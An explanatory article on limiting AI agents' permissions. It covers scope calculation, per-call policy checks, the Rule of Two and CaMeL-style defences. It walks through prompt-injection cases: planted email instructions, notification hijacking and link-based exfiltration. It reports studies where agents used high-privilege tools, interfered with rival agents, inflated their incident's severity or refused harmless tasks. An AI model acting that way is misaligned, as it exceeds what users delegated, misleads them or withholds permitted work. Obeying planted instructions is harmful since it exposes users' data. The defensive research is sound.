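The standard dates from May 2023, but everyday services such as email and calendars seldom offer this much detail. One reason is that the standard provides only the format, so each service has to do the work of deciding which details it will accept, describing them clearly on a consent screen and checking every request against them. Even "only these three guests" is complicated to enforce, because the email service would have to check copied and blind-copied recipients and decide how to handle a mailing list that forwards to hundreds of people. A payment is easier to specify because it has one amount and one payee.

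The assistant also can't ask for access to the thread with the guests at the start, because that thread doesn't exist until the assistant has sent the first message. It would have to come back for a second approval or use a service that automatically extends permission to replies.

Agents also need to know which permissions to request. General-purpose software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often can't choose among a service's ordinary scopes, and writing a detailed request would take more knowledge of the service. MCP's authorisation rules don't build on the Rich Authorization Requests standard, so an agent can't assume that a server will accept requests in that format.

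### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, with IBM Research, works with the scopes that services already have. It sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's real credentials. The agent starts with no permissions. Before acting, it submits a plan of the operations it intends to perform, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that allows them. If the plan needs a scope the user hasn't granted, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or always. MiniScope then checks each request before forwarding it.

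The calculation starts from the service's public documentation, which lists the operations each scope permits. If every operation under one scope is also available under another, MiniScope places the first below the second in a hierarchy. This is more reliable than going by names. For example, the researchers found that Outlook's Mail.Read does not fall under Mail.ReadWrite, although the names suggest it should.

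Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore selects scopes for the whole plan at once by solving an integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. For each scope v, cost(v) is the number of operations it permits, and x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) × x(v) while requiring at least one selected scope to cover each planned operation. For scopes the user has already granted, x(v) stays fixed at 1.

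Suppose, as an invented example, that one scope covers the free/busy check and permits 2 operations, another covers adding an event and permits 8, and a third covers both but permits 30. The solver picks the first two because their permitted operations total 10, compared with 30 for the third.

The number of operations a scope permits is a crude measure of privacy. MiniScope ranks the scope for reading events on all calendars below the scope for reading events only on calendars the user owns, because the second permits more operations. It also ranks permission to read public events equal to permission to read the user's own, since both allow the same operations. Most people would care more about which events an agent can read than about how many operations it can use to read them. Zhu and colleagues designed the solver to accept other measures and leave the choice of a better one to future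 research.

The researchers tested MiniScope on the documented operations of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, with 32 to 247 operations each. A language model wrote the user requests because real ones were scarce and private. Some requests needed one operation, and others needed several, either in one app or across three. The requests covered the available operations unevenly, and those that combined Slack, Gmail and Dropbox used only 15.1% of the operations in those apps.

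For comparison, five language models chose scopes for the same plans. The three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the smallest set in roughly 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. On plans that spanned several apps, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and the open model Qwen3-30B's permitted 2.19 times as many. However, the comparison treated MiniScope's own answers as correct, so no model could score higher than it did. Newer models would probably do better than these 2025 models. The solver still has an advantage, because planted text can alter the plan it receives but can't make it grant more than that plan requires.

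MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. For plans that used several apps, the total rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the total was 20.5 seconds and each request cost about six cents more. These times exclude the wait for the user's answer.

MiniScope can stop an attack that needs a new scope. In the paper's example, a friend's email about a film night contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, and the user, who wanted only a reply, can see that something is wrong. But MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within the granted scopes, such as one that makes an agent with permission to send email write to the wrong person.

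### Whether finer scopes are worth the trouble

Zhu and colleagues could have made MiniScope stricter, for example by having it read the recipient in the agent's plan and limit a Slack permission to that person. They chose broader permissions because they feared that people would approve everything without reading if asked too many detailed questions. The same concern applies to splitting any service's scopes into narrower ones.

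MiniScope's evidence on this burden comes from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, in which the system asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. A simulated security-conscious user had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each operation separately, so grouping operations reduces interruptions. But no real people took part, so the simulation can't show how many confirmation questions it takes before people stop reading them.

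Narrower scopes may also make people more willing to agree. Google tells developers that users more readily grant limited, clearly described scopes, and according to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, users turn down requests with too many permissions. Neither source gives data. Even if both are right, a user who readily approves one narrow request may resent the tenth. Software that works out the scopes for a whole plan, as MiniScope does, can request them all at once, so finer scopes don't have to mean more interruptions.

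Finer scopes give developers more to document, request and test, though Slack still maintains 84 of them. Overlap between scopes also causes some of the difficulty. The language models in the MiniScope study did much better on apps such as Dropbox, where each operation belongs to one scope, than on Google Calendar. Broad access can create work too, because public apps that use sensitive scopes must go through Google's verification or risk an "unverified app" label.

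Developers sometimes request broader permissions than they need even when a narrower option exists. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with the actions those connectors offered, and found six that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting email. They allowed 50 operations, though existing Gmail scopes could have supported everything the connector offered while allowing only 32. A narrower request would have required no extra clicks from the user and no new scopes from Google.

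## Cutting an agent's authority to the task in hand

A permission scope stays the same whatever the user asks the agent to do. Task-scoped authority is narrower because the agent gets access for one task and loses it when the task ends.

An agent's access can be compared with its task using three sets of actions: those the task needs (N), those the user has delegated (D), and those the system technically permits (P). Over-privilege is P minus N, the actions the system permits but the task doesn't need. A scope violation is an action the system permits but the user hasn't delegated, so it falls in P but outside D. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses P and D to study agents that share a workplace system, and counts only violations that change something. For a personal assistant, it makes sense to count unauthorized reading as well, because reading a private message can't be undone.

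Suppose the user asks the dinner assistant to arrange a meal for four next week, lets it move a gym session if necessary, and caps the deposit at $40. Friday suits everyone, but the only restaurant with an available table requires a $60 deposit.

| Action | Needed (N) | Delegated (D) | Permitted (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the three guests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move Thursday's gym session | No | Yes | Yes |
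| Forward a bank statement to a stranger | No | No | Yes |
| Pay the $60 deposit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add the dinner to a calendar connected as read-only | Yes | Yes | No |

Moving the gym session would be pointless, but the user allowed it. The task can't go ahead without the $60 deposit, so the ability to pay it isn't over-privilege, but paying would violate the user's limit. Some of the 2026 incidents suggest that an agent trained to push through obstacles is especially likely to make this mistake. The read-only calendar causes no security problem, but it leaves the job unfinished.

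Ideally, P would contain only actions in both N and D. But N becomes clear only as the task proceeds, and D depends on what the user meant by a short request.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is a weak limit

The easiest way to keep an agent within D is to state the limits in its prompt, but the model reads that instruction alongside everything else it encounters. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that a user's request and the text of a document enter the same planning channel with equal influence, although they deserve different levels of trust. An instruction can therefore only make some actions less likely, whereas a check outside the model, such as a service checking a token's scopes, can rule them out.

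Even without an attacker, agents often use more power than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools that could complete it, three of which had higher privileges than the others. In one, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and could either use the standard HR tools or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual validation. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors, and the agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

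Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices, meaning those that give an agent more privilege than its task needs. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of harmful requests, up from 21.6%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results with training aimed specifically at privilege, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Instructing a model to follow least privilege also helped, but less so after repeated errors.

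*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the same scenarios with eight models in October 2026 and found instructions more effective than in the earlier test. For Qwen3.5-397B, the instruction alone cut the rate of over-privileged tool selection from 38.4% to 9.9%. Also labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced the rate to 2.9%.

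That last figure makes the model look safer than it was. It excludes cases where an agent used a high-privilege tool after trying each of the others once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. With those cases included, Qwen3.5-397B still used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used such tools, but without the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors.

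The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. Both studies used simulated tools and older models, and every scenario contained a safe tool that would work, so the results can't show how often agents overreach in everyday use. They show that an agent with a powerful tool may use it for a job that doesn't require it, which a task-specific check can prevent.

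### Checking each tool call against a policy

In *Progent* (April 2025, revised May 2026), Shi, He and colleagues describe a system of the same name that makes this check. It is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It holds a policy, a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Progent compares every tool call with the rules and refuses any call that matches none.

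In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model drafts the first policy from this request alone. The agent must first find the email, so the policy permits only a search for messages from Alice with that subject.

In an email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account. The agent now needs to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message, so the model proposes a wider policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the two policies. Because the new one permits more, Progent requires approval before using it.

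Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account. Progent accepts this change automatically because it only removes permissions.

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model that drafts policies may detect the attack and leave the policy unchanged. If it follows the instruction and proposes permission to send email, the solver identifies this as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Without that permission, the agent's attempt to forward the inbox matches no rule, so Progent blocks it and returns an error, but the agent can still post the summary.

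Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes prompt injection attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. But operators can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which would allow a fooled model to widen the policy unchecked.

According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), *Progent* also doesn't stop attacks that change the text an agent writes, because it checks only tool calls. In the example, a planted instruction could still make the Slack summary misleading.

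A policy of this kind could set the limits on the dinner that Google's scopes can't express. But it reduces P only for requests that pass through it, because the underlying access token would keep its broader scopes. Anyone who stole the token could use all of them, and so could the agent if it had a route to the mailbox that avoided the check.

### Where the policy comes from

Progent's policy begins with the user's request and changes as the agent learns more. Other systems differ in which information they trust to define the task and when they trust it.

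*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which each service works out the policy for itself. The user's request goes to every service involved, and a language model there translates it into a formula for the call the service should expect. In the paper's example, a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase derives a rule that the recipient must be Citi and the amount must be a quarter of the Citi balance. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to anybody else.

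Chase also needs to know that the $400 figure came from Citi, because an attacker may control the agent. Citi therefore puts the figure in a signed record of its origin, which the agent can pass to Chase but not alter. This lets PAuth enforce a limit that depends on a number nobody knew when the user made the request.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks across banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 tool calls altered in ways such as changing the amount or recipient. PAuth accepted every legitimate task and blocked every altered call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 required at least three tool calls, so asking the user to confirm each call would have caused many interruptions.

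These results rest on demanding assumptions. The request must be unambiguous, the user must review it carefully, and every service must run a language model that translates it correctly. PAuth also creates a privacy risk because each service receives the whole request. The restaurant could read parts meant for the calendar or the bank.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets limits on a coding agent's permissions before the agent opens any project files. A language model uses the user's request and the list of files to predict the permissions the complete task will require. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a maximum set of permissions for the task. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent's permissions must also stay within this maximum. A malicious instruction inside a file comes too late to influence the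 prediction, but a misleading file name still might.

When permissions are set early, the model has to guess what the task will need. Under CapScope's approach, the model handling the request about Alice's email would have had to decide whether to include Slack before anyone knew that the email mentioned it. Progent can expand permissions once that information is available, but then someone has to judge whether the expansion is legitimate. PAuth's method would also work poorly here, because "carry out the actions in Alice's email" doesn't specify a set of operations that a service could derive in advance.

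AgenTRIM, another 2026 system, limits which tools the agent can use at each step, according to Parkinson and colleagues' review of earlier work. Zheng and colleagues argue that no single source can define the whole permission, so their system, IntentCap, draws on several, including the user's request and documents. A language model combines these into short-lived permissions, and a fixed program checks them before anything takes effect.

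Short-lived access alone is a poor substitute for a policy based on the task. *AgentCap* (2026) compares a task-based system with one that limits only the duration of access and the number of calls. In a controlled test, the task-based system completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The other system allowed eight calls before its quota ran out, without checking whether they belonged to the task.

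### Borrowing extra authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting an agent borrow permissions as needed, so that its owner doesn't have to predict them all. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission is leased and draws on a budget for every minute the agent holds it, which discourages excess access. The budget refills over time. The agent loses the extra permission when the lease ends, the agent returns it or the budget runs out, so nobody has to remember to revoke it.

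The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), summed over every extra permission the agent holds. The weight w is higher for more powerful permissions, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of access, which the next section covers.

In the researchers' example, a coding agent has to repair a failed build in a public software project. Its permission to read public issues already sets s at 1.5, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Holding both read and write access from the start raises s to 3 and the charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes and then requests write access, the charge in the second stage is 14 units a minute rather than 12 because of the extra request.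 If it then finishes in another six minutes and returns both permissions, the total is 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both from the start for 20 minutes.

The scheme also limits an attack in which a planted instruction tells an agent to collect the user's private code. As the agent requests more private projects, the budget needed for access climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The agent gains access to eight projects but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out. Exposing eight private projects is still serious, and copying a file can take seconds. A separate ban on publishing after reading private data stops the agent from releasing the code.

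These figures come from a simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. A budget enforced outside the model would limit access even if the model ignored the prices, but it is less certain whether the prices would change an agent's choices. The October rerun tested part of this by showing models a privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 for each tool. Parkinson and colleagues found that this reduced early use of powerful tools on six models, but on four of them most of the reduction was only a delay, as the agents tried every safer tool once and then used a powerful one.

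### Wrong refusals, delay and vague requests

A policy that is too tight can stop legitimate work. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured both this error and the opposite one, granting more permissions than a task needs. The data set was 600 work requests for an invented company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it required from a list of 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, on the same 100 requests after giving it six examples.

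| Model | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system was fit to enforce permissions only if it denied necessary ones in fewer than 10% of tasks and had an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. When set to grant permissions more readily, RoBERTa-large still denied a necessary one in 16% of tasks, and at the strictest setting it did so in 27%.

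The benefit was still large. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared the resulting exposure with that of giving every agent every permission. Limits based on an employee's department reduced exposure by 27.9%, and adding the task-based model brought the reduction to 84.4%. But the calculation also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so part of the apparent security gain came from preventing agents from doing their work.

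A wrong refusal usually means the task fails or the user has to answer another question. The check also takes time. Noyan did not time the two models side by side, but cites published benchmarks of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to begin answering. Smaller models like RoBERTa-large take from tens to several hundred milliseconds. Waiting for a person would usually take much longer. The models' delay matters little if the system sets the policy once, but it could add up in a system like Progent, where a language model may revise the policy after each tool result.

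Vague requests are harder to handle, because a policy can be no more precise than the system's understanding of what the user wants. "Sort out dinner with the usual crowd" leaves open whom the assistant may contact and how much it may spend. A cautious system would ask the user. One that tried to avoid interruptions might permit messages to every recent contact, and an attacker could then target more people while still appearing to follow the request.

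Sharma and colleagues separate ambiguity from authorisation. They suggest that the agent restate the task and ask the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. This is sensible for a dinner, where the user can check three names and a price, but less useful for a long project whose details emerge along the way. The user also has to confirm the task before untrusted text can alter it. Noyan warns that a model choosing permissions will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

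### Whether task-level limits can work at scale

Kanchi goes further than these practical objections and claims that least privilege at the level of a task "is not achievable at scale". Organisations usually grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. Kanchi argues that no organisation rewrites its access policies for each support ticket. Instead, workplace rules limit how people use permissions that their current assignment doesn't require. For example, an engineer who can restart another team's service is still expected to leave it alone unless asked.

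Kanchi tested whether AI agents show the same restraint. Two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared simulated system. Written instructions made each agent responsible for its own release, but the system let either agent cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether the prompt listed interference as a possible action, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times per model.

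None of the three models interfered in any run where the prompt didn't list interference as an action, even though the tool was still available. The following results are from runs where the agents were competing and the prompt did list it.

| Model | Runs with interference, gain not stated | Runs with interference, gain stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 6 of 52 | 18 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 52 | 52 of 52 |
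| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 of 52 | 48 of 52 |

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs of the same test, whereas earlier models interfered in about nine out of ten runs. Better models may therefore need less policing, at least in situations like this one. Kanchi deliberately made interference profitable, so the figures show that agents can interfere under pressure, not how common interference is. They also confirm that a written assignment can fail to limit an agent that nobody has attacked.

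Kanchi offers no measurements for the claim about scale. The claim is persuasive for permissions that administrators maintain by hand, but Progent and CapScope leave the account's existing permissions unchanged and add a temporary check for each task. Noyan disagrees with Kanchi, arguing that AI agents are the first workers for whom task-level limits are enforceable, because their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

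Kanchi's own defence test also weakens the claim. In a second simulation, two agents handled separate security incidents and competed for a shared slot to resolve them. A program that compared each action with the record of assignments blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident, as did a language model acting as a judge. So software can enforce D for each task when a clear record of it already exists, as in many workplace ticketing systems.

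A personal assistant rarely has such a record, so it has to derive D from a sentence or two. Noyan's error rates show how often a model can get the necessary permissions wrong even for labelled office tasks. PAuth's perfect results come from 100 clear requests, and using it widely would require banks, restaurants and email providers to adopt the same system. Task-level limits already look practical for routine work with recorded assignments, but nobody has shown that they work across the full range of what people ask an assistant to do.

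An agent can also cause harm when D is enforced correctly. In Kanchi's incident simulation, the two defences reduced avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to no more than 1. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to move ahead of the other agent, and neither defence detected this because the agent was allowed to edit that record. Similarly, an assistant permitted to email only the three dinner guests could still lie to get them to agree to Friday.

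## Limits on combinations of access

An AI agent can do harm through a series of actions even when each one is permitted. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one. For example, an agent could steal a user's bank statement by combining two ordinary permissions, one to read email and one to send it.

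### Counting the routes

If an agent can read r services and write to w, it can move data along up to r × w routes. Ten services that are both readable and writable give 100 routes, 90 of them between different services. An eleventh would add 20 more routes between different services, ten in each direction. Someone who reviews the agent's permissions one at a time sees only ten read permissions and ten write permissions, each of which may look reasonable.

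Removing write access sharply reduces the number of routes from one service to another. An agent that can read all ten services but write to only two has 18 such routes.

The dinner assistant reads the calendar, the mailbox and the booking site, and it writes to those three and the payment service. Data can therefore take 3 × 4 = 12 routes, nine of them between different services. Arranging the dinner requires most of these. For example, the user's free evenings go from the calendar into an email, and the agreed date goes from the guests' replies to the booking site. But nothing in the mailbox needs to reach the payment service, because the restaurant's booking page supplies the payee and the deposit. Closing that route would stop a planted email from redirecting the payment, without hindering the booking.

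The count is only an upper limit, and it gives every route the same weight, even harmless ones such as copying a weather forecast into a calendar. Leaving out routes that return to the same service can also be a mistake. The bank-statement theft, for example, needs only the mailbox, because the assistant both finds the attachment and sends the message there. Judging a route requires knowing who can put text in front of the agent, what private data the agent can read, and who receives what it writes.

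### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails, because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions or no way to receive the data.

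A single tool can give an agent all three kinds of access. GitHub's connector for agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. But when a user connects tools from several companies, no single company can fix the combination.

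Outward channels can also be hard to recognise. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening one of these emails could make the user's device request an image from an outside server, and that request could carry stolen data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on Willison's warning. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or make purchases. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

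The dinner assistant has all three properties. The table shows how a developer could try to remove each one.

| Property to remove | Change to the dinner assistant | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads emails only from the three guests | An attacker may control a guest's account, and the restaurant's page is also outside text |
| Private data | It sees free and busy times and the guests' replies, but no other email | Gmail's scopes can't separate these replies from the rest of the mailbox, so other software has to |
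| Outward action | It drafts messages, bookings and payments for the user to send | The user has to be available at every step |

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or hold excessive permissions, and a user can still approve a harmful action without reading it.

Reading notifications and operating a phone's functions are each reasonable for an assistant, but an assistant that can do both may let strangers influence what the phone does, because they can often choose a notification's text by sending a message. The security company SafeBreach used the content of notifications to hijack the Android Utilities agent in Google's widely used Gemini assistant, according to The Hacker News. The attack did not require a malicious app on the phone. Google mitigated the problem on its own servers in November 2025, and SafeBreach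 published its findings in June 2026.

### Whether useful assistants need all three

The main objection to the Rule of Two is that it excludes the assistants people want most. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, especially background work where stopping for a person's approval would be disruptive.

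One reply is that an agent may not need all three properties at the same time. Meta's example is an agent that uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This works for a research task with a clear break between the two stages, but not for arranging the dinner, because the assistant has to write to guests and restaurants after it has seen the calendar.

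A developer can also narrow a property instead of removing it. Willison thinks outward communication is the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk.

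Exceptions can undo such restrictions. Anthropic restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but made an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had exploited those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

Better models might make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on its coding tool, Claude Code, in a mode where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like normal set-up steps.

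A fixed set of scenarios also can't show how a model would fare against an attacker who keeps changing tactics. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in its test without any added defence, but warns against treating this as general immunity, because in larger tests adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model tested. Willison argues that even stopping 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

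### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is a different answer to the objection. It lets an agent keep all three properties but prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the agent's plan. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), building on Willison's idea of dividing an agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

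A privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete plan, written as a short program. For the dinner, the program might find the user's free evenings, email the guests, extract a common date from their replies, book a table, pay a deposit of up to $40 and add the event to the calendar. The model writes the program before any guest has replied, so text planted in a reply can't influence the plan.

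Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. It stores the result of each tool call in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives. To find the common date, the interpreter passes the replies to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. If a reply contains an instruction to forward a bank statement, it might affect this model's output, but the program has no step for forwarding anything.

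The quarantined model could still return false information, such as an attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore uses a form of information-flow control, labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits all their restrictions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines the permitted readers of a combined result as the intersection of the sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

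Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their labels against a policy. The policy could block any payment whose recipient was taken from an email, which would close the dinner assistant's route from mailbox to payment. It could also block sending the summary to A, who isn't allowed to read one of the summary's sources.

Labels are easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. Suppose a marker starts at "yes" with a public label, and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is not low.

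CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it, so its policies can't easily express rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before the agent uses any tool. For example, it could reject a dinner plan in which the agent might pay before the restaurant confirms the table. It would then give the privileged model an example of the fault so the model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

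Odersky and colleagues have their agent write code in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could pass classified data to a function that can write files or use the network.

### Security and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. The tasks involve simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tools. Combining each task with every attack goal in the same category gives 949 attacks.

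In their review, Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure in the original 2025 tests than defences that filter the available tools or mark untrusted text. However, systems like this usually complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and a similar Microsoft system, FIDES, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

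Several 2026 systems build on the same ideas. Garby and colleagues made an agent called RANDORI and verified its label tracking with machine-checked proofs. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents in a system called multi-CaMeL. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans, then checks the flow of data. The three evaluations used different models and tests, so the results below aren't directly comparable.

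| System | Test | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | AgentDojo banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 | Completed about as many as CaMeL without its policy checks |
| multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo adapted for several agents | 0 of 949 for each of five models | On a separate benchmark, completion was about 25 percentage points lower than with no defence; for the two strongest models, about 14 points lower |
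| SPA | AgentDojo | 0 of 949 | Completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when flow checks were on |

In SPA's results, only 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded without flow checks. Adding the checks blocked those four but also rejected many legitimate plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. The dinner assistant has to pass data this way when it uses a date from a guest's email to book a table.

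AgentDojo has also become less informative as models have improved. With no added defence, attacks on the multi-agent version succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, but 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting completed tasks understates the value of label-based defences. An agent without such a defence often has to stop for approval before each important action, and the usual comparison doesn't measure those interruptions. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

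Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is also given the policies when it plans, and reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it. One confirmation could then cover a list of ten jobs, such as the one in Alice's email, which CaMeL's fixed plan can't handle. However, a user who overlooks a planted instruction in that email would be vouching for it too.

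Screen automation is harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to screen-based agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice that might appear. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

Even then, a web page can mislead the agent into choosing the wrong branch of a valid plan. For example, the agent might click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this because they depend on knowing what an action means. The meaning of a "send email" command is clear, but a click might cancel or confirm a booking, depending on what is under the pointer.

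### Combinations across several agents

Agents that are secure individually can be insecure as a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent retrieved the applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

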